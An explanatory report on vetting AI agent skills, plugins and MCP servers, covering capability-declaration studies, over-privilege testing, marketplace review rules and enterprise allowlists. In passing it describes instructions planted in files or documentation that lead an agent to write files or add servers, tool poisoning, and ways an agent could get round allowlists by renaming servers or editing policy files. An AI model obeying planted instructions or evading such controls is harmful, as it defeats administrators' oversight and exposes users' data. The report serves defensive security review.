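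Even a correct finding may make little difference when an agent uses the tool. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, including contradictions between a skill's own documents. They then built 49 tasks, each designed to make an agent encounter one of these faults, and compared agents' scores with the original skill and a repaired version. Repairs raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average score from 0.741 to 0.877 out of 1, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 0.870 to 0.893. DeepSeek more often detected the fault and worked around it. Because the tasks were designed this way, the results don't show how often an agent would encounter such faults in ordinary work.

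Overclaiming was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 41 of the 97 runs in which a fault led an agent to a wrong result. Li and colleagues had dismissed overclaiming as harmless, whereas Fan and colleagues mostly left out undeclared features because they considered them benign. The two groups were measuring different kinds of harm. An agent that relies on a missing feature fails at its task, but one that uses the PDF converter gets the text it wanted, so the tool would get a perfect score on a test that checked only the finished document.

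## Comparing declared capabilities with observed use

Running a tool shows what it did on one occasion. A reviewer can compare that with what the author declared and with what the files would allow. This gives three sets of capabilities for any skill:

- **D** (declared) contains the capabilities that the author states.
- **S** (static) contains those that a reviewer infers by reading the bundle, meaning the skill's instructions, scripts and other files.
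- **O** (observed) contains those that a tester records while an agent uses the skill.

S − D means the capabilities in S that are missing from D, and the other subtractions work the same way.

### One skill, three sets

Suppose a skill called `sales-report` turns a spreadsheet into a weekly report and uploads the finished version to a reporting service. Its `allowed-tools` field, which lists tools the agent may use without asking, contains the tools for reading and writing files. Following the skill's instructions, the agent runs a Python script that never writes a file. The script reads the spreadsheet and prints the report on the screen. To upload the finished version, it also reads an access token from a settings file and sends the report over the network.

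A tester asks the agent for a preview, so the script stops before the upload. During the run, the agent also reads the machine's environment variables to find its copy of Python.

D = {read files, write files}

S = {read files, run commands, read credentials, use the network}

O = {read files, run commands, read environment variables}

| Comparison | In the example | What the reviewer should do |
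|---|---|---|
| S − D (under-declared) | Run commands, read credentials, use the network | Judge the skill by S, and ask the author to disclose the rest |
| D − S (over-declared) | Write files | Remove the pre-approval |
| O − D (used without declaration) | Run commands, read environment variables | Repeat the request without the skill to find out what caused each action |
| S − O (available but not seen in use) | Read credentials, use the network | Test a request that should trigger the upload, using a fake token |

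A gap in S − D does not prove deceit. The author may want the user to approve every command, in which case leaving commands out of `allowed-tools` is correct. The field also has no term for credentials, so the author could only mention the token in prose.

Some undeclared capabilities deserve more suspicion than others. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compared declared and actual capabilities in 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry, then used rules and a language model to sort the mismatches into oversights and likely attacks. They labelled as adversarial 56% of undeclared credential capabilities, 37% of those for network access and 10% of those for file access. Nobody checked the intent labels against human judgement, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. Their analysis also records that data leaves the machine but not where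 it goes, so a reviewer of `sales-report` would still have to check that the destination address belongs to the reporting service.

The over-declared permission is a risk even though the script never writes a file. While the skill is active, the agent can write files without asking, including when it follows an instruction planted in the spreadsheet. If the permission is removed, the user has to answer at most one extra prompt.

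The environment variables are in O but not in S, since nothing in the skill's files mentions them. Here the agent read them on its own initiative, but code that the skill downloaded while running could produce the same result, and that would be much more serious. If the agent reads the variables again when given the same request without the skill, the harmless explanation becomes more likely.

### What 6,309 skills declared and did

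Pandey and colleagues collected evidence for all three sets from 3,947 skills on skillsmp and 2,362 on ClawHub. They scanned the skills between 28 July and 25 August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody installs, so their percentages don't describe either marketplace as a whole.

A language model estimated S by reading every file in each bundle and listing the capabilities it found. Four fixed checks looked for passwords in the code, commands that download and run a program, invisible characters, and program files that a reader can't inspect. To collect O, the researchers then had an agent use all but three of the skills in a sandbox, however harmless the skills looked. Software recorded the agent's tool calls, processes and network traffic, and a model from a different company assessed most of these records.

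Half of the skills could run shell commands. About 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could use the network and 13% could read credentials. In total, 4,431 skills (70%) had at least one capability that the researchers considered elevated. Shell access matters most because an agent that can run any command can usually reach files and the network that way.

Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers declared their tools in `allowed-tools`. The researchers compared these lists with S for the five kinds of capability that both could express. These kinds don't include credentials or environment variables.

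Of the 770 skills, 457 (59%) under-declared, meaning they omitted a capability they used, and 304 (39%) over-declared, meaning they listed one they didn't need. Each count includes 157 skills that did both. The declared capabilities of the other 166 (22%) matched their observed use.

Most of the capabilities that authors omitted were shell commands and network access, while most of those they listed unnecessarily were file reading. An omission can mislead a reviewer but leaves the user's permission prompts in place, whereas an unnecessary entry removes prompts and so lets the agent do more without asking.

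On ClawHub, 88% of the skills with a list under-declared, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Inferred from the published totals, at least 99 of the 382 skillsmp lists over-declared and about 118 under-declared. The two errors may therefore have been about equally common on skillsmp, and much of the overall result comes from ClawHub.

The sandbox runs gave some support to the static comparison. The researchers saw 91 of the 770 skills use at least one capability that `allowed-tools` could express, and 54 of those 91 used one that the skill's author hadn't listed. This is direct evidence that sessions go beyond the declarations, but the sample is small and the agent, rather than the skill, may have caused some of the activity.

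### Exposure without malice

Pandey and colleagues scored malice and exposure separately. The malice verdict estimates whether the skill's author meant to do harm. The exposure score, from zero to ten, estimates how much harm the skill's capabilities would allow. It rises with factors such as how independently the agent acts and whether it keeps memory between sessions.

| Exposure | Judged benign | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious | Share judged benign |
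|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 98% |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 85% |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 75% |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 95% |

Among skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 were judged benign and 315 suspicious or malicious. A registry that screened only for malice would therefore approve about four out of five of the skills that could do the most damage. `sales-report` could easily be one of them. Its author means no harm, but the skill gives one script access to a credential, a company's sales figures and a network connection.

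Some of the skills classed as benign might be attacks that the scan missed. To check, reviewers read every file in 140 of these skills, chosen at random, and found no attacks. This implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 2.1% of the 5,971 skills classed as benign, or about 125, are attacks. Even if all 125 were at high or critical exposure, nearly 1,200 benign skills would remain at those levels.

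The malicious and suspicious verdicts are less certain. The researchers published before human review of these verdicts was finished, so they don't report how many were correct. About a third of the skills with any sign of malice were tools for attacking computer systems, which security testers also use. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict.

On ClawHub, the share of skills that the researchers counted as risky rose from 62.4% in the lowest download group to 69.6% in the highest. Skillsmp had a similar rise across its groups, probably because popular skills do more. Popularity had no such relationship with malice, so a high download count doesn't establish that a skill is safe or limited in what it can do.

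Pandey and colleagues suggest that registries look for dangerous combinations of capabilities. They found 397 skills that could both read credentials and use the network, and 628 with the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to content from strangers and a way to send data out. They consider these groups small enough to read by hand, which is true of their sample. But if the trifecta were equally common in a registry of 100,000 skills, reviewers would have about 10,000 to read, which would take more than 1,600 hours at ten minutes each.

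### Why reading and running give different answers

Reading the files and running the skills usually led to different findings. The table shows how many skills each method flagged using its own threshold, which is why the totals differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Flagged by | For malice | For exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Reading only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Running only | 33 | 708 |
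| Either method | 336 | 3,339 |

Of the skills flagged for exposure by either reading or running them, both methods flagged 29%. For malice, the overlap was only 3%. Much of the disagreement comes from what each method can detect. Reading found 776 skills whose instructions let the agent go beyond its task, while running found 182, since an agent may not use all that freedom in one session. Running found more of the problems that spread beyond the component where they began, 730 compared with 526 for reading.

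A sandbox run covers few of the paths through a skill. Half of the skills could run shell commands, but Pandey and colleagues recorded shell use in only 518, or about one in twelve. They also found a family of skills with a setup script that permanently changes the agent's settings. No instruction in those skills mentions the script, so the test agent never ran it, although a user or another program still could. The researchers therefore treat O as a lower bound on what a skill can do.

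The bound is imprecise because the agent also acts on its own, and may run commands to look around the system before it opens a skill. To filter out this activity, the researchers discarded any process or tool that appeared in at least half of all runs, along with four programs they knew the agent used. Such a filter can miss actions the agent rarely takes, and can discard a common action that a skill did cause.

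A better test is a control run, in which the agent gets the same request without the skill. Most skills had no control run. For those that did, the agent ran shell commands and read environment variables in every control run, so neither action is good evidence about a skill in this study. For some of the 54 skills that went beyond their declarations, the undeclared command may have come from the agent rather than the skill.

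Three of the paper's five authors work at Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner. The company benefits from a finding that malware checks miss most exposure, because its product measures exposure, and no outsider has evaluated the scanner. The authors disclose both facts. They haven't released the scan reports, skills, prompts or scoring rules, so nobody else can fully check the results. They will consider requests only for summary tables and a list of exposure scores without names.

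### Judging an action by the task

A list of capabilities doesn't settle whether an agent should use one of them for a particular request. For example, uploading a sales report is right if the user asked for the upload and wrong if the user only wanted a preview, even though the skill, its declaration and its code are the same in both cases.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, test for this difference. Their program is unrelated to the SkillScope that He and colleagues used to compare descriptions with code. For an action *a* and a user's request *p*, their rule is:

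over-privileged(*a*, *p*) := ¬Auth(*a*, *p*) ∨ Unnec(*a*, *p*)

Auth means that the request authorises the action, Unnec means that the agent could complete the task without the action, and ¬ means "not". An action therefore fails if the user didn't authorise it or the agent didn't need it to complete the task.

SkillScope starts by turning the skill into a graph. Each action in the instructions or scripts becomes a node that records an operation and its object, such as "send" and "report", and each condition also becomes a node. The links between nodes show the order of the actions, how data passes between them, and where an instruction starts a script or uses its output. A language model helps convert the instructions into nodes, and ordinary program analysis handles the scripts.

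Next, a language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose. It drops actions that clearly fit that purpose and keeps any that look excessive or that only some requests would justify. For each remaining action, the program traces the paths that lead to it and has a model write a user request for each path. If a request needs a file or a code repository, the program creates a simple one.

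An agent then carries out each request twice in a sandbox, once with the original skill and once with the suspect action removed or disabled. A judging model decides whether the request authorised the action. It also compares the two runs to check whether the one without the action still completed the essential steps and gave the user what they asked for.

One real skill, `deep-work`, tracks periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. When a user asks for a chart of the last seven days, the agent only needs to read local records and draw it. But the skill also includes instructions to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect details of the machine, its network settings and its command history. The user's request doesn't authorise either of these actions.

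On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 that were over-privileged and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 68,312 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp. It found suspect actions in 8,328 skills and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. About 84% of the confirmed skills had over-privileged actions in their instructions and 23% had them in their code (some had both), so a reviewer who read only the code would miss most of these skills.

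The researchers reviewed 300 of the skills SkillScope flagged and estimate that 94% of its 6,590 results are valid. If it had wrongly flagged 6% of all the harmless skills, more than half of those results would be false alarms. The harmless skills in the smaller test may have been harder to classify than usual, since the researchers chose them to cover many kinds of operation. The review doesn't measure how many over-privileged skills SkillScope missed.

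This standard is stricter than a declaration check. If `sales-report` declared network access, a declaration check would pass it for both the preview and the upload. SkillScope would fail it if the script uploaded a report when the user had asked only for a preview. But SkillScope's result depends on which requests it tries and how a model interprets what each request authorises.

The removal test can also be too strict. Suppose a skill saves a backup before it edits a file. The edit succeeds without the backup, so the test could classify a sensible precaution as unnecessary.

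If a skill gets exchange rates from two services but needs only one, the test could find each unnecessary while the other remained, even though removing both would break the skill. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem for permissions in general. It challenges the assumption that a task always has a single smallest set of permissions, and recommends showing the alternative sets to whoever approves the tool. Severity ratings may not help that person choose. For example, Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where software can request data or actions) and one that reaches 355.

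### Why phone apps asked for too much

Earlier research on phone apps found the opposite error from the one Pandey and colleagues report. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes Stowaway, a program that finds Android apps that request permissions they don't need. In the terms used here, Stowaway measured D − S.

Android's documentation listed the permissions for only 78 of its functions, so the researchers worked out the rest. They changed Android to record every permission check, then ran automated tests on its functions and found 1,259 that required a permission. Stowaway used these results to calculate the largest set of permissions each app could need, then compared that set with the permissions the app requested.

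About a third of the 940 apps requested permissions they didn't need, and more than half of those requested only one extra. The researchers examined 40 apps by hand and confirmed 17 of Stowaway's 18 warnings. So few extra permissions per app suggests that most developers were trying to request the right ones. Some confused permissions with similar names, copied bad advice from message boards or left in a permission they had used for testing. Others misunderstood which app needed the permission. For example, 81% of the apps that requested the camera unnecessarily opened the phone's own camera app, which took the picture for them.

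Stowaway looked only for extra permissions, because a missing one caused an obvious failure. Android checked permissions in a part of the system that the app couldn't alter, and refused the call if the permission was missing. Extra permissions caused no such failure and could even help the developer. Android didn't automatically install an update that requested more permissions than the previous version, so a developer could avoid that delay by asking for more at the start.

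Pandey and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that leaving a capability out of `allowed-tools` causes no such failure. They extend the contrast to voice assistants, where the evidence is less straightforward. For *SkillVet* (2021), Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues collected 199,295 listings for Amazon Alexa skills, which are third-party voice apps, and reported bad privacy practices in about 43% of the skills that requested permission to use personal data. But the skills ran on remote servers, so the researchers couldn't compare the permissions with the code and compared them with each skill's privacy policy. A skill that needed a user's address could fail the check because its policy didn't mention addresses.

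*SkillExplorer* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly tested the behaviour of 30,801 voice apps for Amazon and Google devices, using a program that talked to the apps and answered their questions as a user would. It found 1,141 apps that asked for private information without following the marketplaces' rules, and 68 that kept listening after the user told them to stop. This behaviour is closer to using an undeclared capability than to requesting an unnecessary permission.

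The voice studies still support the explanation based on enforcement, because undeclared collection appeared where the platform's controls didn't apply. Amazon required a permission before a skill could take an address from the user's account, but a skill could also ask the user for it aloud. Edu and colleagues found skills that bypassed the permission system this way, and others that did so by having users link an outside account.

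The extent of the reversal depends on what counts as a declaration. Pandey and colleagues counted only `allowed-tools`. Wu, Li and Liu also counted the description and other information about the skill, and found 250,706 mismatches. Of these, 135,187 (54%) were undeclared capabilities and the other 46% were declared capabilities that the skill didn't have. Many of the latter may come from templates that skill authors copied without removing what they didn't need. The two studies count different things, since one skill can have many mismatches. Even so, over-declaring is common among agent skills, and the clearest evidence for a reversal concerns one optional field, mainly on ClawHub.

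### Narrowing permissions from usage logs

An organisation can use a log of a tool's ordinary use to reduce its permissions. The host records each tool call with its arguments, and monitoring software records the files and network addresses that the tool's programs access. After some weeks, an administrator compares the log with the tool's permissions and removes or restricts any that the tool hasn't used.

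Suppose `sales-report` starts with permission to read any file and contact any server. After 40 sessions, the log shows that it read spreadsheets in only one folder and uploaded reports to only one address. The administrator can limit it to that folder and address. The skill keeps both capabilities, but it can no longer read the user's password file or send reports anywhere else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes access to a tool from the recipients, paths and amounts the agent may use with it.

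The difficulty is that a missing entry may only mean that the need hasn't come up yet. If a skill needs a capability in a share *q* of sessions, and the sessions are independent, then:

chance that *n* sessions never use it = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one session in a hundred needs a capability, the chance that a log shows no use of it is 67% after 40 sessions and 5% after 300. Some work also happens only at certain times of year. A log from January to March won't show a report that the company files every December, however many sessions the log covers.

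A permitted list based on logs can also include a permission that the skill should never have had. If `sales-report` sent a copy of every report to an advertising company, the log would record the company's address in every session, and the administrator might add it to the list. *PRISM* (2026) makes the same criticism of older methods that derive permissions from past authorisation records. These methods assume the records are trustworthy and reproduce them without testing whether each permission was needed. To find the extra copy, someone would have to question the address or test the skill without it, as SkillScope does.

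There is little direct evidence that logs can be used to safely narrow the permissions of third-party skills. Pandey and colleagues list monitoring ordinary sessions as future work, and ask whether it could catch harmful actions without disrupting legitimate ones. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes one system, Agent-Sentry, that learns from records of past runs, including where each argument in a tool call came from. It limits new calls based on what it has learned and the user's intent. A call that resembles past behaviour can therefore still fail if it doesn't fit the current request.

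Removing over-privileged actions from a skill can also prevent legitimate uses. In the SkillScope experiment, which used generated requests rather than user logs, Wu and colleagues tested two ways of restricting 95 skills with confirmed over-privilege. When they removed the over-privileged actions outright, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks, because an action that one request didn't need was essential to another. When they rewrote the skills so that each action ran only if the request called for it, agents completed all 249.

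The rewritten skills also reduced over-privileged actions from 472 to 54, counting each action once per request that triggered it. Some of the remaining actions occurred because the agent overlooked the new restrictions. SkillScope had written these into the skills' instructions, so they worked only when the agent followed them.

Asking a model to predict which permissions a tool needs isn't a reliable substitute for watching the tool in use. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that were sensitive or unused. Making the models more cautious would correct the excessive grants but could make the omissions worse.

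Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether narrowing works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes counting the attacks a system prevents, the legitimate actions it blocks and the work it creates for users. An administrator can reduce the number of legitimate actions blocked by having the host ask the user before a capability's first use instead of blocking it. With `sales-report`, the company's December filing would then cause one prompt, and the user would have to decide whether the request was genuine.

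## Who approves a new tool and on what evidence

Up to three parties may approve a plugin from a public directory: the company that runs the directory, the user's employer, and the user. They see different evidence, and an administrator can collect usage logs only after a tool has been approved. One company's approval doesn't count with another. For example, OpenAI tells developers that a listing in Anthropic's marketplace doesn't transfer to its own.

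### OpenAI's plugin review

OpenAI runs a single plugin directory for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, before submitting a plugin, a developer must verify their identity, or their company's, under the name that will appear in the directory.

The developer then uploads the package as a ZIP file. OpenAI scans every skill in it, which can take two hours, and all of them must pass before the developer can submit the plugin. The directory doesn't accept packages with hooks, which run commands automatically. A developer who needs hooks has to distribute the plugin another way, and users then install it without this review.

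Next, the developer connects the plugin's MCP server and proves control of its domain by posting a code there. OpenAI then scans the server's tools and copies each one's name, description, schemas and annotations into the draft, along with the server's general instructions. OpenAI therefore has the text that the model will read, which the official MCP Registry doesn't collect.

OpenAI blocks a submission unless every tool has explicit values for `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, with a written justification for each value. A justification can't override a label. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describes a developer who sets `readOnlyHint` to false but writes that the tool is "functionally read-only". OpenAI still treats it as a tool that can make changes until the developer corrects the label on the server and scans again.

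OpenAI also defines the labels more strictly than the protocol does. It counts sending a message that can't be unsent as destructive, and it doesn't allow a tool that writes logs to be labeled read-only. Under that rule, a weather tool that saves a history of the user's cities couldn't be labeled read-only unless its code changed. OpenAI's developer guidelines, *Plugins*, also advise against input fields for a city or coordinates, though the MCP specification's `get_weather` example has one.

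A developer who submits a plugin with a server to OpenAI must supply five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it shouldn't. A notes plugin, for example, should find notes about a product launch but shouldn't delete all the user's notes. Reviewers also get a video and, if the plugin needs a login, a test account with sample data. Common reasons for rejection include wrong test results, annotations that don't match a tool's behaviour, and tool replies containing personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention.

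Only one version of a plugin can be in review at a time. To change the package during the review, the developer has to cancel and resubmit. After approval, the developer decides when to publish.

This review is good at catching careless mistakes but gives weaker protection against a dishonest developer. If a fault appears in one ordinary request out of ten, there is a 43% chance that eight randomly chosen requests will all miss it, and a dishonest developer can choose requests that are certain to miss it. OpenAI stores the tool definitions but not the server's code, so a remote server that secretly kept a copy of every note could pass all eight tests. OpenAI says only that it "may" perform automated scans or manual reviews, so approval doesn't prove that a person examined the plugin.

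### Anthropic's directory rules

Anthropic calls a remote MCP server in its directory a connector. When a developer submits one, Anthropic scans it automatically for compliance with its policies and by default lists it with a Community label. Anthropic then automatically selects some connectors, from listings flagged as highly useful to Claude's users, for a slower review in which people test every tool. Those that pass receive a Verified label. People might therefore never test a powerful connector that has few users.

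According to Anthropic, the tools of a connector labeled Community have the same access as any other connector's once the user connects it, and verification "isn't a security audit". Unlike OpenAI and the MCP Registry, Anthropic doesn't require proof that the developer owns the server's domain, although under its criteria the domain should match the service.

Anthropic is usefully stricter about tool design. It rejects a general-purpose tool that can both read and change data, such as an `api_request` tool that accepts any kind of request. The developer has to split it into separate tools for reading and writing, so that a fixed label can be accurate for each. Explaining the difference in the tool's description isn't enough.

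Anthropic also requires a tool's description to match what the tool does, with no unexpected functions or missing features. That would exclude most of the inconsistent tools that Shi and colleagues found, if reviewers noticed them. Other rules prohibit tool-poisoning methods, including hidden instructions and descriptions that direct Claude to get instructions from elsewhere. The directory doesn't accept software that moves money unless Anthropic has agreed in writing.

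In guidance online in April 2026, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing annotations. Software can find a missing annotation without running the tool, so this figure doesn't show how often reviewers catch a false annotation.

Plugins go through a different process, and Anthropic has more to examine. It reads the plugin from a GitHub repository, which must be public before the listing goes live, and runs a security scan on each version. A version may pass, fail or wait for a human reviewer. If it fails, the developer may see a category such as "Sends data to an undisclosed destination", which would fit the supposedly local PDF converter in Shi and colleagues' survey. By default, an Anthropic reviewer publishes each version that passes, but Anthropic can allow later versions to go live automatically.

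According to Anthropic, local servers can enter the directory only as part of a plugin, so their files can be inspected. If a plugin relies on a remote server, the scan covers the plugin's files but not the server's code.

A listing may also cover only part of what a vendor offers. Anthropic lets a vendor list a connector with cautious settings and give business customers a separate address with more permissions. Claude treats the second address as a custom connector, which Anthropic hasn't reviewed. An administrator who looked up the vendor in the directory could easily assume that the review covered both addresses.

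### What administrators can allow or block

Some hosts allow almost any tool until an organisation sets its own rules. Anthropic notes that anyone running Claude Code can connect any MCP server by default. Organisations usually restrict this with an allowlist, which identifies a server by its web address, the command that starts it, or its name.

Users choose server names, so someone could label any server `github` and get it past a list that checks only names. GitHub's own controls had this weakness. In September 2025, GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* introduced a "Registry only" policy to stop developers from using servers outside a company's private registry. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* now says that users can get around the policy by editing a configuration file, because the policy compares only names or IDs. GitHub's *MCP server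 usage in your company* recommends a newer allowlist instead.

GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes the replacement, an allowlist that can match addresses and exact commands and blocks any configuration it can't verify. OpenAI's Codex has a similar list, which requires both a server's name and its identity to match. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes ChatGPT's controls, which apply to connected services ("apps") and to individual actions within them. According to Microsoft, each MCP server in Agent 365, its system for managing a company's agents, is a permission that an administrator has to grant.

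| Host and setting | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, managed allowlist | Servers whose address or command isn't listed | Copilot in editors other than VS Code |
| GitHub Copilot, "Registry only" | Servers missing from the private registry | Servers that a user disguises with a listed name |
| Claude Code, `managed-mcp.json` | Nearly all servers outside a fixed set | Connectors that the Claude desktop app supplies to its own sessions |
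| Claude Code, locked allowlist | Unlisted servers that users or plugins add | Built-in servers, and skills that need no server |
| Codex, `requirements.toml` | Servers that don't match an approved name and identity | Any server, if the administrator sets no list |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, app controls | Most new apps until an administrator enables them | Skills that don't depend on a blocked app |
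| Microsoft Agent 365, permissions | A server, until an administrator grants the agent access | Every granted server, if the administrator approves them in bulk |

Defaults vary even within one company's products. ChatGPT Enterprise generally starts with new plugins and apps disabled, whereas ChatGPT Business starts with apps enabled. In April 2026, Microsoft was still rolling out the control for allowing or blocking individual servers.

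Small details can make an allowlist less effective. In Claude Code, users can add servers through their own allowlists unless an administrator locks the list with a second setting. Claude Code compares a local server's command word for word but doesn't compare its environment variables, some of which can change which code the command loads. Anthropic's sample entry, `npx -y server`, has no version number, so the command can fetch different code after it has been approved.

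A policy may also not reach everywhere people use an agent. Anthropic says that Claude Code sessions in its cloud don't read a policy file on the user's laptop. Sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, don't fetch the Claude Code policy set in the online admin console. A company that uses all of these needs to deliver its policy in more than one way and check that each works.

Server allowlists have no effect on a skill that uses only the agent's existing tools. An organisation can restrict where plugins come from. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* describes private marketplaces where owners choose which plugins members see. Anthropic also scans skills and plugins that members of Enterprise organisations upload. It blocks those it judges malicious and adds a warning to those it can't fully verify. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*,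 an owner can override a block, but only for the blocked version.

The scan doesn't cover MCP servers, skills that members create with Claude, or anything the organisation installed before turning scanning on. It also isn't available to organisations with zero data retention or a HIPAA configuration, which is the setup for handling American health records. Those organisations are likely to hold some of the most sensitive data, so they need another way to check skills.

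Microsoft recommends going beyond a single company-wide list and recording a decision for each combination of server and agent, so that approving a mail server for one agent doesn't give every agent access to email. It also says the policy should specify how often to review approved servers.

### When the user or the agent chooses

A person with an individual account has no administrator and may have little evidence beyond the connector's description, its label and the permissions it requests at login. They can also bypass the directory and create a custom connector by entering a server's address. On Claude's Team plan, members who can't enable a connector see a Request button, and an owner of the organisation's account decides whether to approve the request.

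Agents now also help users find tools. Claude can suggest any connector in Anthropic's directory during a conversation, including Community connectors that may not have been tested by a person. A person still has to connect any service Claude suggests. OpenAI may also suggest plugins that have proved useful and popular.

Coding agents can go further because they run commands and edit files. A user adds a server to Claude Code with `claude mcp add`, and an agent with unrestricted access to the command line could run the same command. If the user had already approved such commands, the new server might go unnoticed. The agent could add the server in response to an instruction planted in a project's documentation as easily as in response to a request from the user.

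A locked allowlist still helps, since Claude Code checks each server as it loads, no matter who added it. The list normally sits in a system folder that only an administrator can change. But when Claude Code runs in Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows, the user can change the Linux policy folder, and so could an agent running as the user. GitHub's "Registry only" policy has a similar weakness, because an agent that can edit the configuration file can rename a server.

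Recent versions of Claude Code can receive skills from a connected MCP server without a separate installation, and Anthropic's skill scanner doesn't check these skills. Someone who approved the server for its tools may therefore have let in skills whose instructions nobody reviewed. Administrators can turn this feature off for servers other than connectors from claude.ai.

An agent can find a tool and draft the request for it, but it shouldn't approve the request, because the text that led it to request the tool may have come from an attacker. A person or a fixed policy should decide, and can approve less than the agent asked for. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* shows how a Codex user can keep a plugin's server but enable only two of its tools, `read` and `search`.

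### A request and a decision

A good request gives the approver enough information to refuse part of it. In the example request below, a finance analyst wants to use the `sales-report` skill, and a colleague in the security team has tested it.

| Item | Entry in the request |
|---|---|
| Owner | The analyst, who will answer for its use; the publisher's verified account is also listed |
| Purpose | Prepare one sales report a week and upload the finished version |
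| Version | 1.4.0, with a hash of the files that the tester examined |
| Capabilities | Read and write files, run a Python script, read a credential, use the network |
| Data reached | Needs one folder of spreadsheets, but the agent can read the analyst's whole home directory |
| Credentials | A token that can add, read and delete reports |
| Evidence | A scan, a comparison of the description with the script, and sandbox runs with and without the skill |
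| Expiry | 90 days, or earlier if any file changes |

The scanner flagged the script because it reads a token and contacts an outside address. An upload needs both, so the approver shouldn't reject the skill for that alone. The sandbox runs are more informative. The script stayed offline when the tester asked for a preview, and when the tester asked for an upload, it sent one report to the reporting service and nothing anywhere else. The agent read the machine's environment variables both with and without the skill, so the skill probably didn't cause that.

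The evidence supports the purpose, but the requested access is too broad. The script never writes a file, so the approver removes permission to write files. The analyst's task doesn't involve old reports, so the approver asks for a new token that can only add reports. The approver also has the agent run in a sandbox. Apart from what the agent itself needs to work, the sandbox allows access only to the spreadsheet folder and the reporting service.

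With those changes, the approver allows version 1.4.0 for this analyst's agent for 90 days. The rest of the finance department would need a separate decision. If the company couldn't limit the network connection, the approver could allow only the preview and have the analyst upload the report by hand. That would take the analyst a minute or two a week, which is worth it to keep the token away from the agent.

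Suppose the publisher offered the same service as a remote MCP server instead. Anthropic's rules would require separate tools for reading and uploading, and OpenAI's would require the publisher to mark the upload as a write action. But the upload tool could still accurately be labeled closed-world, because OpenAI treats a private company account as a closed environment even when another firm hosts it, and non-destructive, because adding a new report destroys nothing. According to Yao and colleagues, Codex CLI doesn't ask the user before running a tool with those labels. An approver who wanted the analyst to confirm each upload would have to set that rule separately.

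### Delay, workarounds and limited attention

Anthropic's scan of an uploaded skill usually takes a minute or two, so most of the delay comes from waiting for human review. Anthropic's review times depend on the length of the queue, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how long its plugin reviews will take. Neither company expedites reviews.

Employees who tire of waiting for approval may bypass it. They could have Claude write a skill that does the same job as the tool they requested, which Anthropic's scanner wouldn't check, or paste company data into an unrestricted personal account. Poor communication could make this more likely. When Claude Code blocks a server that someone has been using, the server may disappear without a message, and the user may mistake this for a fault to work around. Anthropic advises administrators to tell people which servers a new policy will block.

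No one knows whether any of this approval reduces harm. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report on their review pages how many harmful tools their reviewers stop or miss, and there appear to be no published studies comparing incidents in organisations with and without an approval process. Scanner tests measure how well software recognises bad tools, which is only one part of the approval decision. The case for approval therefore rests on reasoning about particular safeguards. For example, an agent can't delete reports with a token that lacks permission to delete them, even if the reviewer misjudged the publisher.

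Reviewers also can't give every request as much attention as `sales-report` received. An organisation could start by reserving full review for skills that can both read credentials and use the network, about 6% of those that Pandey and colleagues examined. That group would include `sales-report`. It could decide most other requests with a scan and a short form, though it would still need a way to catch tools that are dangerous only in combination.

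## Changes to a tool after it has been approved

The approver allowed version 1.4.0 of `sales-report` based on tests of that version's files. Those results don't apply to version 1.4.1. They may not fully apply to version 1.4.0 a month later either, since a tool can rely on external libraries, servers and web pages that may have changed.

| What can change | Who can change it | Do the approved files stay the same? |
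|---|---|---|
| The package | Its publisher, or someone who steals the publisher's login | No |
| A library that the tool depends on | The library's maintainers | Yes, unless the package includes a copy |
| A remote server's code | The server's operator | Yes |
| A remote server's tool descriptions | The server's operator | Yes |
| A web page that a skill refers to | Whoever controls the page | Yes |
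| The owner of the repository | The current owner, or someone who takes over the account | Yes, until the new owner edits them |

### Dependencies

A dependency is separate software that a tool needs to run. Suppose the script in `sales-report` draws charts with a public library, and the skill names the library but not a version. The installer will normally fetch the newest version. A tester who installs the skill in September and an analyst who installs it in November may run different code, even though the skill's own files are identical.

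A developer can prevent this by pinning the dependency to one exact version. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency (99%) left at least one unpinned. For 75 skills, a dependency came from a host that a stranger might be able to take over. The researchers scanned each skill once, so they measured how many skills could change in this way but not how many did. They also checked only that each named package existed, so a lookalike registered by an attacker would have passed.

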